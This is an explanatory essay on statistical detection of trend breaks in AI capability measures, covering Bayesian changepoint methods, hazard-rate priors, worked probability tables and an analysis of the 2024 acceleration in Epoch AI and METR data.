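The Kalman filter lets the slope drift a little between releases, but a regime change is usually more abrupt. The trend holds for years and then breaks, and the old slope no longer predicts later scores. Bayesian changepoint detection assumes breaks of this kind. After each new score, it calculates how likely it is that the trend has broken, and how long ago.

### Run lengths and the recursion

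Adams and MacKay (2007) described the standard algorithm in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Fearnhead and Liu independently developed the same method in 2007.

The algorithm tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. After eight models the run length could be anything from 0 to 8. A run length of 3 means that the current trend began with the third most recent model. A run length of 0 means that the old trend ended with the latest model, so the next release will start a new one. Every possible run length has a weight. When a new score arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

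1. For each run length *r*, it uses only the last *r* scores to calculate how probable the new score was. This is the predictive probability.
2. It multiplies each weight by its predictive probability and by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the hazard rate, the prior probability of a break at that point. The result is the weight of run length *r* + 1. Adams and MacKay call this growth.
3. It multiplies each old weight by its predictive probability and by *H*, and adds up the results. The sum is the weight of run length 0, a reset.
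4. It divides every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities. This is normalisation.

In symbols, growth and reset are a single recursion:

$$P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; P(x_t \mid r_{t-1}, x^{(r)})\; P(r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is all scores so far and $x^{(r)}$ is the scores in the current run. The first factor is $H$ if the run resets, $1 - H$ if it grows, and zero otherwise. The second is the predictive probability. The third is the weight from the previous release, so nothing older needs to be recalculated.

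If the hazard rate is constant, the algorithm always gives run length 0 a probability of *H*, however strange the latest score is, because growth and reset use the same predictive probabilities. Evidence of a break appears instead in the probability of run length 1, which is the probability that the surprising model was the first of a new run.

The algorithm forecasts the next score by averaging the forecasts from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. An analyst therefore doesn't have to choose how far back from the latest model to look. Short run lengths gain weight when the old data stop predicting well.

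Unlike a Kalman filter's gain, the gain now grows with the size of the surprise. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a neuroscience paper, uses a simplified changepoint model in which the gain is

$$\alpha = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\tau,$$

where Ω is the probability that a break has just happened and *τ* is the ordinary gain when there is no break. A mild surprise leaves Ω near zero, and the estimate moves by the usual fraction. An extreme one pushes Ω towards 1, and the estimate jumps almost all the way to the new observation. Heavy-tailed noise has the opposite effect, so an analyst who allows for breaks but not for outliers will overreact to a freak score.

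### Sloping trends and irregular release dates

Adams and MacKay assume that what happens after a break is independent of what came before. With a trend line, the new line could then start at any height, so you could learn almost nothing about its slope from a single score. The *Bagel* method (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing at most one break, so that the new line can depend on the old one. After a break at date *τ*, it adds $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 t$ to the old line. Setting $\gamma_1 = -\tau\gamma_2$ makes the two lines meet at the break, which gives a slope change. Fixing $\gamma_2$ at zero gives a step, and leaving both parameters free allows a step and a slope change together.

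The list of possible break dates grows with every observation, so programs that monitor long data streams often discard the least probable ones. Yang and colleagues show how this can fail. In one simulated series with a change at observation 1,500, a program that kept only 50 dates discarded some that looked highly probable by observation 2,000. An AI trend contains only a few dozen models, so an analyst can keep every date.

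Because AI models are released at irregular intervals, the trend should use calendar time rather than the number of models released, and the hazard rate usually should too. In their analysis of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, Adams and MacKay counted weeks rather than explosions and set the hazard rate at one break per 1,000 weeks, or about one every 19 years.

A hazard of 5% per two months equals 26% per year, or 1.2% per two weeks. An analyst who instead applied 5% to each AI model release, with a release every two weeks, would assume a 74% chance of a break each year. That figure would rise whenever developers released more versions, even if nothing else changed. A higher hazard may be justified at major releases, since a new training method usually arrives with a new generation of models, but minor versions shouldn't each count as a new chance of a break.

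### Updating on three models

In the running example, the trend rises by 15 points a year, the scatter is 2.5 points, and a model at month 2 scores 5 points above the line. Suppose the analyst gave a 5% prior probability to the slope having doubled since the previous model. A doubled slope predicts an excess of 2.5 points at month 2, and an unchanged slope predicts none. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the observed score is under one hypothesis than under the other, is

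$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5^2 - 2.5^2}{2 \times 2.5^2}\right) = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5.$$

The prior odds of a faster trend were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 0.24, so the surprise raises the probability of a faster trend from 5% to 19%.

In that calculation, everything that ordinary scatter explains badly counts as evidence for the doubled slope. The table adds a third hypothesis, a step of 5 points, also with a prior of 5%, and follows all three through a second model at month 6 and a third at month 12. It considers only a break between the model at month 0 and the surprising one, whereas the full algorithm would also allow later breaks. All scores are distances from the old line.

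| Scores so far | No change | Step of 5 points | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| +5 | 60.3% | 24.7% | 15.0% |
| +5, then 0 | 94.5% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| +5, then +5 | 19.4% | 58.9% | 21.7% |
| +5, then +7.5 | 2.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| +5, +5, then 0 | 70.9% | 29.1% | under 0.1% |
| +5, +5, then +5 | 4.3% | 95.7% | under 0.1% |
| +5, +7.5, then +10 | under 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
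| +5, +7.5, then +15 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Adding the step cuts the probability of a doubled slope from 19% to 15%. A 5% prior for an outlier of the same size would cut it further, to 12%.

If the next model falls on the old line, it almost eliminates the faster trend. If it is instead a second strong model, at +7.5, it nearly rules out the old trend but leaves step and slope tied. A doubled slope predicts exactly +7.5, but the step fitted the first score better by the same margin. A third model can break the tie only if its score is near one of the two predictions. A score of +10 would be midway between them and leave the tie unbroken.

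The tie at +10 also shows a weakness of the set-up. Bayesian probabilities compare only the hypotheses somebody wrote down, and the list leaves out a slope of 25 points a year, which would predict exactly +10 at month 12. The step also has an advantage because it is exactly as large as the surprise.

A fairer version allows both kinds of break to have any size, in either direction. With the spreads used earlier (5 points for steps and 15 points a year for slope changes), the first surprise raises the probability of a slope change only from 5% to 9%. The average estimate of the slope rises by 1.3 points a year, from 15 to 16.3, close to the 1.1-point rise that ordinary least squares gave with eight earlier models. But the changepoint analysis puts most of the probability on no change in slope and a little on a large one, while least squares describes a small change that has probably not occurred.

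Forecasters sometimes do this averaging intuitively. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such forecast of METR's time horizons for the end of 2026. The forecaster calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster, and soon concluded that 24 hours was too low.

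### How much the prior decides

The next table repeats the calculation with hazards of 1% and 20%. The three-hypothesis columns use the same hazard for a step and for a doubled slope, and each entry is the probability that the slope has doubled.

| Hazard per two months | After +5, without the step hypothesis | After +5 | +5, then 0 | +5, then +5 | +5, then +7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.05% | 11.6% | 44.6% |
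| 5% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| 20% | 52.8% | 30.1% | 1.2% | 25.9% | 49.8% |

These hazards correspond to an average of one break every 17 years, every 3.3 years and every 10 months. After one surprising model, and without the step hypothesis, an analyst with the lowest hazard thinks a doubled slope is very unlikely, while one with the highest thinks it is more likely than not. The second model reduces the disagreement, and if a third scores +15, all three analysts put the probability of a doubled slope above 99.9%.

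An argument about what a single surprising model means is largely about the hazard rate, and it would go better if people stated the rate they assume.

### Where a hazard rate could come from

Adams and MacKay chose their hazard rates by hand. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) introduces an algorithm that instead infers the rate from the data while it looks for breaks. But estimating the rate well requires a series with several breaks, and AI trends don't have that many.

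The best-known candidate is the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures had risen faster than a single line fitted from 2023 would suggest, and that two separate lines predicted unseen data best. The measures cover many of the same models, so this is closer to one break than to three. One break in three years is a rate of about 5.6% per two months, near the middle value in the table, but the 95% confidence interval for a rate based on a single event runs from about 0.1% to 27% per two months, which includes every hazard in the table.

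A prior distribution on the hazard rate makes the assumption visible but doesn't solve the problem. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, a psychology paper, starts with a beta distribution, which acts like a count of imagined earlier periods with and without breaks. If an analyst treats every hazard rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then sees one break in 18 two-month periods, the average estimate is 10%. An analyst whose starting count is equivalent to one break in 100 periods gets 1.7% from the same data, and both have used the data correctly.

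Counting breaks in hindsight is also biased, because people searched for the 2024 break when progress already seemed faster. A stricter or looser search would have produced a different count. More elaborate models of the same scores won't settle whether the trend changed, either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

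The remaining source is knowledge of how AI developers make progress, which can help estimate both the total hazard and its split between steps and slope changes. For example, the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration may have come from developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, until it used about as much computing power as the initial training on text. The post argues that if this catching-up then stopped, the whole episode would have moved the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year. Somebody who finds this convincing should give more of the hazard to steps. Other technologies could supply more examples of breaks, but choosing which ones to count is another judgement that can change the answer severalfold.

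A single hazard rate is hard to defend, so it is more honest to report the result for both a low and a high rate.

### On-trend releases are evidence too

A surprising model can raise the probability of a break only if other results would have lowered it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the rule in a few lines. If *E* is a possible observation, then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E),$$

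so the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals the prior. (*H* here is a hypothesis, not the hazard rate.)

The simple version of the running example illustrates the rule. It has two hypotheses and a 5% prior for a doubled slope before the month 2 score is known. The score favours a doubled slope if it is more than 1.25 points above the old line, halfway between the two predictions. This has a 33% probability, and the average posterior for a doubled slope in those cases is 10.6%. In the other 67% of cases, the average is 2.3%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two averages combine to 5%, the same as the prior.

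A model exactly on the trend line lowers the probability of a doubled slope from 5% to 3.1%. This change is small and easy to overlook, but on-trend releases are common, and someone who updates upwards after each impressive model and ignores the ordinary ones will come to believe in an acceleration even if there isn't one. The probability of a break stays above zero during a long steady stretch, because every new interval adds another chance that the trend has broken since the last release.

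The rule applies to an average over both hypotheses, so it doesn't prevent learning. In a numerical example on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, a hypothesis that starts at 50% rises to an average of 60% if it is true and falls to an average of 40% if it is false. But nobody can expect to be more confident of a break, on average, after the next few models than they are today.

### How people detect regime changes

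*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested how well people do this kind of updating. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The experimenters varied how often switches happened and how different the urns were, and told participants both figures.

If the first ball is blue, the correct probability that a switch has occurred depends heavily on those figures. It is 3% if the chance of a switch is 2% and the urns are 60% and 40% red, but 69% if the chance of a switch is 20% and the urns are 90% and 10% red.

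In one study, 40 participants each watched 18 sequences of ten balls and estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. When a blue ball appeared in the most unstable (20%) and precise (90/10) condition, the median participant raised the probability by 11.6 percentage points, while the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 23.1. In the most stable (2%) and noisy (60/40) condition, the median increase was 2.2 points, while the correct one was 5.6. Participants responded to the difference between conditions, but not enough. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, most of all in the most unstable and precise one.

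Another 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball, and this time overreaction was more common. They changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. A Bayesian first predicts blue when a switch becomes more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, participants first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average, but in the most unstable and precise condition they waited until it was 90%.

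Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people focus on the signal and give too little weight to the process that produced it. They predict relatively more overreaction when the process is stable and the signals are noisy, and relatively more underreaction when the process is unstable and the signals are precise. They don't predict the overall level of either. To check whether random error explained the pattern, they gave 32 more participants sequences chosen so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every condition. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 showed it in most comparisons.

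A single AI model released soon after a possible change in trend is a noisy signal. At month 2 in the running example, the score lands above the halfway point between the two predictions 69% of the time if the slope has doubled and 31% of the time if it hasn't changed. That makes it about as informative as one ball drawn from urns between Massey and Wu's noisiest pair (60/40) and their middle pair (75/25). With a hazard of 5%, overreaction is the greater danger here. By month 12 the two predictions are six scatters apart, so a model released then is a very precise signal, and people may well be too slow to accept it.

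This extrapolates from experiments in which students judged draws from urns. Forecasters have more expertise and more at stake, but their task is harder because nobody tells them the hazard rate.

### False alarms and delay

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to announce a new rate of progress or replace the old slope in a published forecast. The usual rule is to announce a break once its probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches real breaks earlier but raises more false alarms.

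The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of the scatter after observation 500, too little to see by eye. A detector with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

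The running example has the same trade-off. The table uses the simple version, with two hypotheses and a 5% prior, and assumes the analyst knows the old trend line and the possible break date.

| Announce at a probability of | False alarm at month 2 | Real doubling caught at month 2 | False alarm at month 6 | Real doubling caught at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 2.3% | 16% | 2.0% | 87% |
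| 50% | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 74% |

At month 2, neither threshold works well. The lower one misses five in six real doublings, and the higher one misses nearly all of them. Waiting four months for a second model helps far more than moving the threshold. Performance would be worse in practice because an analyst also has to consider steps and uncertain break dates.

For a step, the minimum delay follows a simple approximation when false alarms are rare:

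$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}$$

Here *α* is the rate of false alarms per observation, and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence for the break from each observation after it, measured as a log likelihood ratio. If the noise is normal, *D* is half the square of the step's size in standard deviations of the noise. If an analyst tolerates one false alarm per 100 releases, a step of 5 points, or two standard deviations, takes about 2.3 releases to detect, and a step half that size takes about nine.

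Evidence of a slope change builds up faster with time because the old and new trend lines keep diverging. With a model every two months, the same calculation gives a detection delay of three models (six months) for a doubled slope and five models (ten months) for a halved one, and no choice of algorithm removes this delay.

An analyst who distrusts every available hazard rate can instead choose the threshold by simulation. Yang and colleagues generated 500 series without a break and set the threshold so that 5% of them raised an alarm. The assumed prior probability of a break then doesn't affect when the alarm sounds, because changing it shifts the threshold to match. The calibration has to cover the whole monitoring period, because each release is another chance of a false alarm. Tests that search for an unknown break date have the same problem. It also helps explain why the detector that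 Ho and colleagues ran on steady simulated data raised so many false alarms.

This approach controls errors but doesn't give the probability that a particular alarm is real, which still depends on the hazard rate. If real doublings have only a 1% chance of occurring in any two months, even the seemingly stricter rule of announcing only scores of +5 or more at month 2 would produce about 14 false alarms for every real one.

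## The 2024 speed-up, a change established in hindsight

The best-supported change of pace in AI capabilities happened in 2024. By most estimates, the slope afterward was 1.4 to 2 times the slope before. No single model established the change, and the most thorough analyses appeared more than a year later.

### How soon a detector notices a doubled slope

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data before applying it to real scores. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, doubled the rate of progress partway through, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from those scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. The detector raised an alarm if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

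With moderate noise, it detected a doubled slope within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, slopes that rose fourfold or eightfold were hardly easier to detect than a doubled one.

Two to three months is much quicker than the six months calculated earlier for detecting a doubled slope. One reason is that 600 models in ten years means a release every six days, while the earlier calculation assumed one every two months. The detector also raises many false alarms, at a rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, even if the detector caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a doubling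 by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which raises a 5% prior to 12%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

### The break in the real scores

Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 when they used real scores from 2023 onwards. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the index's original scale. This ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, this means the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested a fall from about 7 months to 4. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 reduced the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

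Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on the ECI, with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, only 17 of which had set a record. Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared residuals. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1), and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

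A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. This gave a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. If the chance of a break in any two-month period is 1%, the chance of at least one in four years is 21%, and the Bayes factor raises this to roughly 61%. If the two-month chance is 5%, the probability rises from 71% to 93%.

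The early scores are also uncertain. When Epoch AI announced the result, it urged caution about ECI estimates from before 2023, which account for four of the 17 records.

### Four measures and eight curves

The ECI analysis left out the possibility that progress had sped up gradually, without a break. In April 2026 Epoch AI addressed this by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

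| Curve | Form | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Step and slope change together |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if BIC favours it | Constant rate, or one slope change |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Steady speed-up |
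| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Speed-up set by *p* |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Speed-up proportional to the rate itself |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite score on a finite date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five data points, measured how badly the curve predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. It had chosen the average error over the following six months as its main measure in advance. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and tried four ways of selecting models, which did not change the main conclusions.

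Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the curve with a separate trend for reasoning models did best across them. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for a sudden break, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

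WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and developers had not targeted that setting in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

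Cross-validation penalises curves that fit noise, but it can't remove hindsight from the choice of which curves to compare, because nobody would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models before any existed.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also doesn't fully explain the speed-up, because non-reasoning models sped up too, starting before o1-mini came out. In a later fit, with records up to June 2026, Epoch AI put progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones, but that 6 averages two very different periods. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year.

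This may be why the fitted break falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The method could also have shifted the date, because a fit that forces its two lines to join will place the break too early when a jump and a change in slope happen together. Epoch AI's lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and they meet in February if extended backwards.

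### A plateau, a step or a lasting slope change

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models and finds that the curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. It also proposes a model in which a time horizon is the product of basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The curve for basic ability is steepest in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. On this view, the speed-up came from a new technology in its early, fast phase and will fade unless another breakthrough follows.

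Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. The single S-curve has already failed. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which here falls around June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling should have been between three and four hours. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two-part model is harder to rule out because it allows rapid gains from reasoning well into 2026.

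The speed-up could also have been a single step up in late 2024, which Epoch AI's own data could not rule out at first. The published fit, with a slope change in April 2024, has a sum of squared residuals of 138. A fit with a constant slope of 8.8 points a year and a 7.3-point step at the release of o1 in December 2024 has a sum of 147. Both use four parameters, so the slope change described the 17 records only slightly better.

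The next models' scores made it possible to tell the two fits apart. The table extends both fits, which use only records up to November 2025, and compares them with later record scores from Epoch AI.

| Record model | Release | ECI | Slope change predicts | Step predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.3 | 152.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.7 |
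| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.8 | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.7 |

The slope change's predictions are never off by more than 1.5 points, while the step's fall further behind and end up almost 6 points too low. Epoch AI re-estimated the index between the two sets of scores, which moved some record models by about a point, too little to explain the step's error. The faster slope had lasted for two years by then.

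### Could the measurements have caused it?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show a speed-up in 2024. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the two may not corroborate each other, because both may contain the same measurement artefact.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate models of similar ability more sharply than older benchmarks do. In the ECI's formula, their slopes average about 1.5 times those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice before a statistical adjustment that shrinks the estimates. If the same improvement in ability produces a bigger gain in score on newer tests, steady progress can look like acceleration. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for this, but the correction depends on all benchmarks following the same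 logistic curve.

METR's suite has a similar break between short and long tasks. About a quarter of its tasks are single, very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. A small improvement on each step has a larger effect on a long task. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, it gains 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but its success rate on a task with 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. Lewis finds that the share of METR's tasks that models pass starts to rise faster at about the point where the short tasks run out.

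WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no speed-up, which fits this explanation. But it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, because developers had not trained models for its restrictive setting. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could be sharper while the ECI still measures progress correctly, and older ones may have shallow slopes only because most models tested on them score close to the maximum.

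The objection seriously weakens the claim that two independent measures agree, and it makes the ratio of 1.85 less trustworthy as a measure of progress in AI itself. But it doesn't show that progress was steady. The on-trend scores of 2026 can't show whether AI sped up, because sharper tests would keep the slope high for as long as they stayed in use. Forecasters of ECI scores should use the steeper slope either way, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the underlying technology sped up.

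Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with METR's scale. They find that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small gain in ability can move a model's time horizon across that whole range. If frontier models had crossed it just after the break, the speed-up could have been spurious.

If the break came in April 2024, the easy range could account for some of the first six months of faster growth, but not for what followed. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024. That is one doubling every 7.8 months, inside the easy range. The frontier then rose from 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.9 months in a range where difficulty rises normally.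 Opus 4.5's score is very uncertain, but ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released five days earlier, still gives a doubling time of 5.4 months.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates reproduced METR's published trend almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their result mainly undermines comparisons between jumps inside the easy range and jumps outside it.

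### The first release to show the change

o1-mini is the natural candidate, since it set an ECI record in September 2024 and introduced the new kind of model. Yet its score was not surprising by the standards of the time. A line through the nine earlier records in Epoch AI's data rises by 8.3 points a year and typically misses them by about 4 points. The next table shows how far later models were above that line. The last column divides this distance by the expected forecast error, which includes uncertainty about the line itself.

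| Record model | Release | Points above the old line | Multiple of forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11.3 | 2.0 |

None of these models would have justified announcing a new rate of progress alone. The evidence came from a run of records that all landed above the old line, with a gap that tended to grow. (These are also the scores as Epoch AI estimated them later, and an analyst in 2024 would have had fewer benchmarks to work with.)

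Analysts accepted the change gradually. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility in March 2025, when o1 was the only model to have set an ECI record since o1-mini. Ho and colleagues published their near-miss in late 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) wrote in its annual impact report, without qualification, that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating. By then 16 months had passed since o1-mini's release, and eight more models had set records. The eight-curve study came out three months later, after two more records.

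Starting the trend line at GPT-4 would make the old rate of progress look too slow and o1-mini look extraordinary, because GPT-4 was about 5 points above the longer trend and held the record for nearly a year. A line through the five records from GPT-4 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 2.3 points a year in Epoch AI's later scores. o1-mini is 7.4 points above that line, almost five times the expected forecast error.

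## Choosing the time window and the break date after a surprise

The choice of window matters as much for METR's time horizons as for judging o1-mini. The table gives doubling times in days for three windows. The March 2025 figures come from Kwa and colleagues, and the January 2026 figures come from METR's comparison of its old and new task suites.

| Models released | March 2025 | January 2026, old tasks | January 2026, new tasks |
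|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 212 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 191 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 104 | 109 | 89 |

In the last column, estimated time horizons on the same suite of tasks grow 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold a year, depending on the window. Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 shortened the doubling time by 55%, while the new tasks shortened it by 19% for models since 2024.

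The choice of time window changes the forecast by years. Going from o1's time horizon to one month takes eight doublings, which would take 4.6 years at 212 days each and 2.3 years at 104. Fuller simulations by Kwa and colleagues gave a central date of late 2029 on the long trend. On the 2024–2025 trend, the central date was about 2.5 years earlier, with half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

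The doubling time measured for 2024 depends on the starting point. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. His 2024 figure is nearly twice the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models. The starting point could explain most of the gap. At the beginning of 2024, the best model was a version of GPT-4 from the previous November, with a horizon of 8.6 minutes. The first 2024 model in the data, Claude 3 Opus, had a horizon of only 6.4 minutes. A line fitted to the five 2024 models starts from that lower point and gives a doubling time of 107 days. Measuring from the GPT-4 record to o1 in December gives 180 days.

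### The case for each window

A long window gives a more precise slope. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the window multiplies the standard error of the slope by 2.8 and gives each model more leverage on the fit. Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem with their exploratory data, which covered nine models, only two of them from 2023. The doubling time was about six months on the whole set and three months on 2024 alone, and they concluded that no extrapolation from the data would be robust. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them score models back to GPT-2, and found that the trend since 2023, extended backwards, roughly matched the longer one.

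But those early scores come from a different kind of test. GPT-2 could not run with METR's tools, so Kwa and colleagues assumed that it would fail every longer task, which they report barely affects the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* questions whether such old models belong in a forecast, and its main analysis leaves them out. A METR researcher replied that the more sharply accelerating curves in that analysis would probably fit the years since 2019 badly. So the old models can help rule out curves, even if they provide little evidence about the current rate.

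The best argument for a short window is that the causes of progress may have changed. If training on long sequences of actions did raise the growth rate, a line that starts in 2019 also averages in the years before such training. But neither a short nor a long window can capture a cause that has not yet taken effect. Kwa and colleagues list two such causes. Developers may be unable to repeat the 10,000-fold increase in training compute since GPT-2, and AI may start to automate AI research.

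A short window also depends heavily on the newest scores, where METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurement matters most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder.

If the trend really has broken, the best window usually starts a little before the break. Hansen's lecture slides, *Structural Breaks* (2012), cite a result by Pesaran and Timmermann that the precision gained from including some earlier observations outweighs the small bias they add. Suppose models come out every three months with a scatter of 2.5 points, the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year just after one release, and four more models follow. A line through those four typically misses the new slope by 4.5 points a year. Adding the last one or two models from before the break cuts the typical error to 3.2, but adding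 a third raises it to 4.7. This assumes the analyst knows the break date and the size of the change. Hansen thinks that in practice, splitting the data at the estimated break works about as well as anything else.

### Testing one date and searching for the best one

Kwa and colleagues suggested a formal test of the difference in slope if the faster growth continued. The classic one is the Chow test. The analyst picks a break date, fits one line to all *n* models, and then fits separate lines to the models before and after that date. The test asks whether the second line reduces the residuals by more than chance would:

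$$F = \frac{(SSE_1 - SSE_2)/k}{SSE_2/(n-m)}$$

$SSE_1$ and $SSE_2$ are the sums of squared residuals from fitting one line and two lines, respectively. *k* is the number of parameters that may change at the break, here two (height and slope), and *m* is the total number of parameters, here four.

The Chow test is valid only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the scores. In 1960, Quandt proposed calculating *F* at every possible date and using the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, and for decades nobody had worked out how high. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives thresholds that account for the search, based on 100,000 simulations. They apply to *k* × *F* in large samples. With two parameters and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 5.97 for a single date in the middle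 of the sample and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70%. At a 1% risk, they are 9.23 and 15.56. Someone who searches the middle 70% but applies the 5% threshold for a single date will find a break in roughly a third of series that don't have one.

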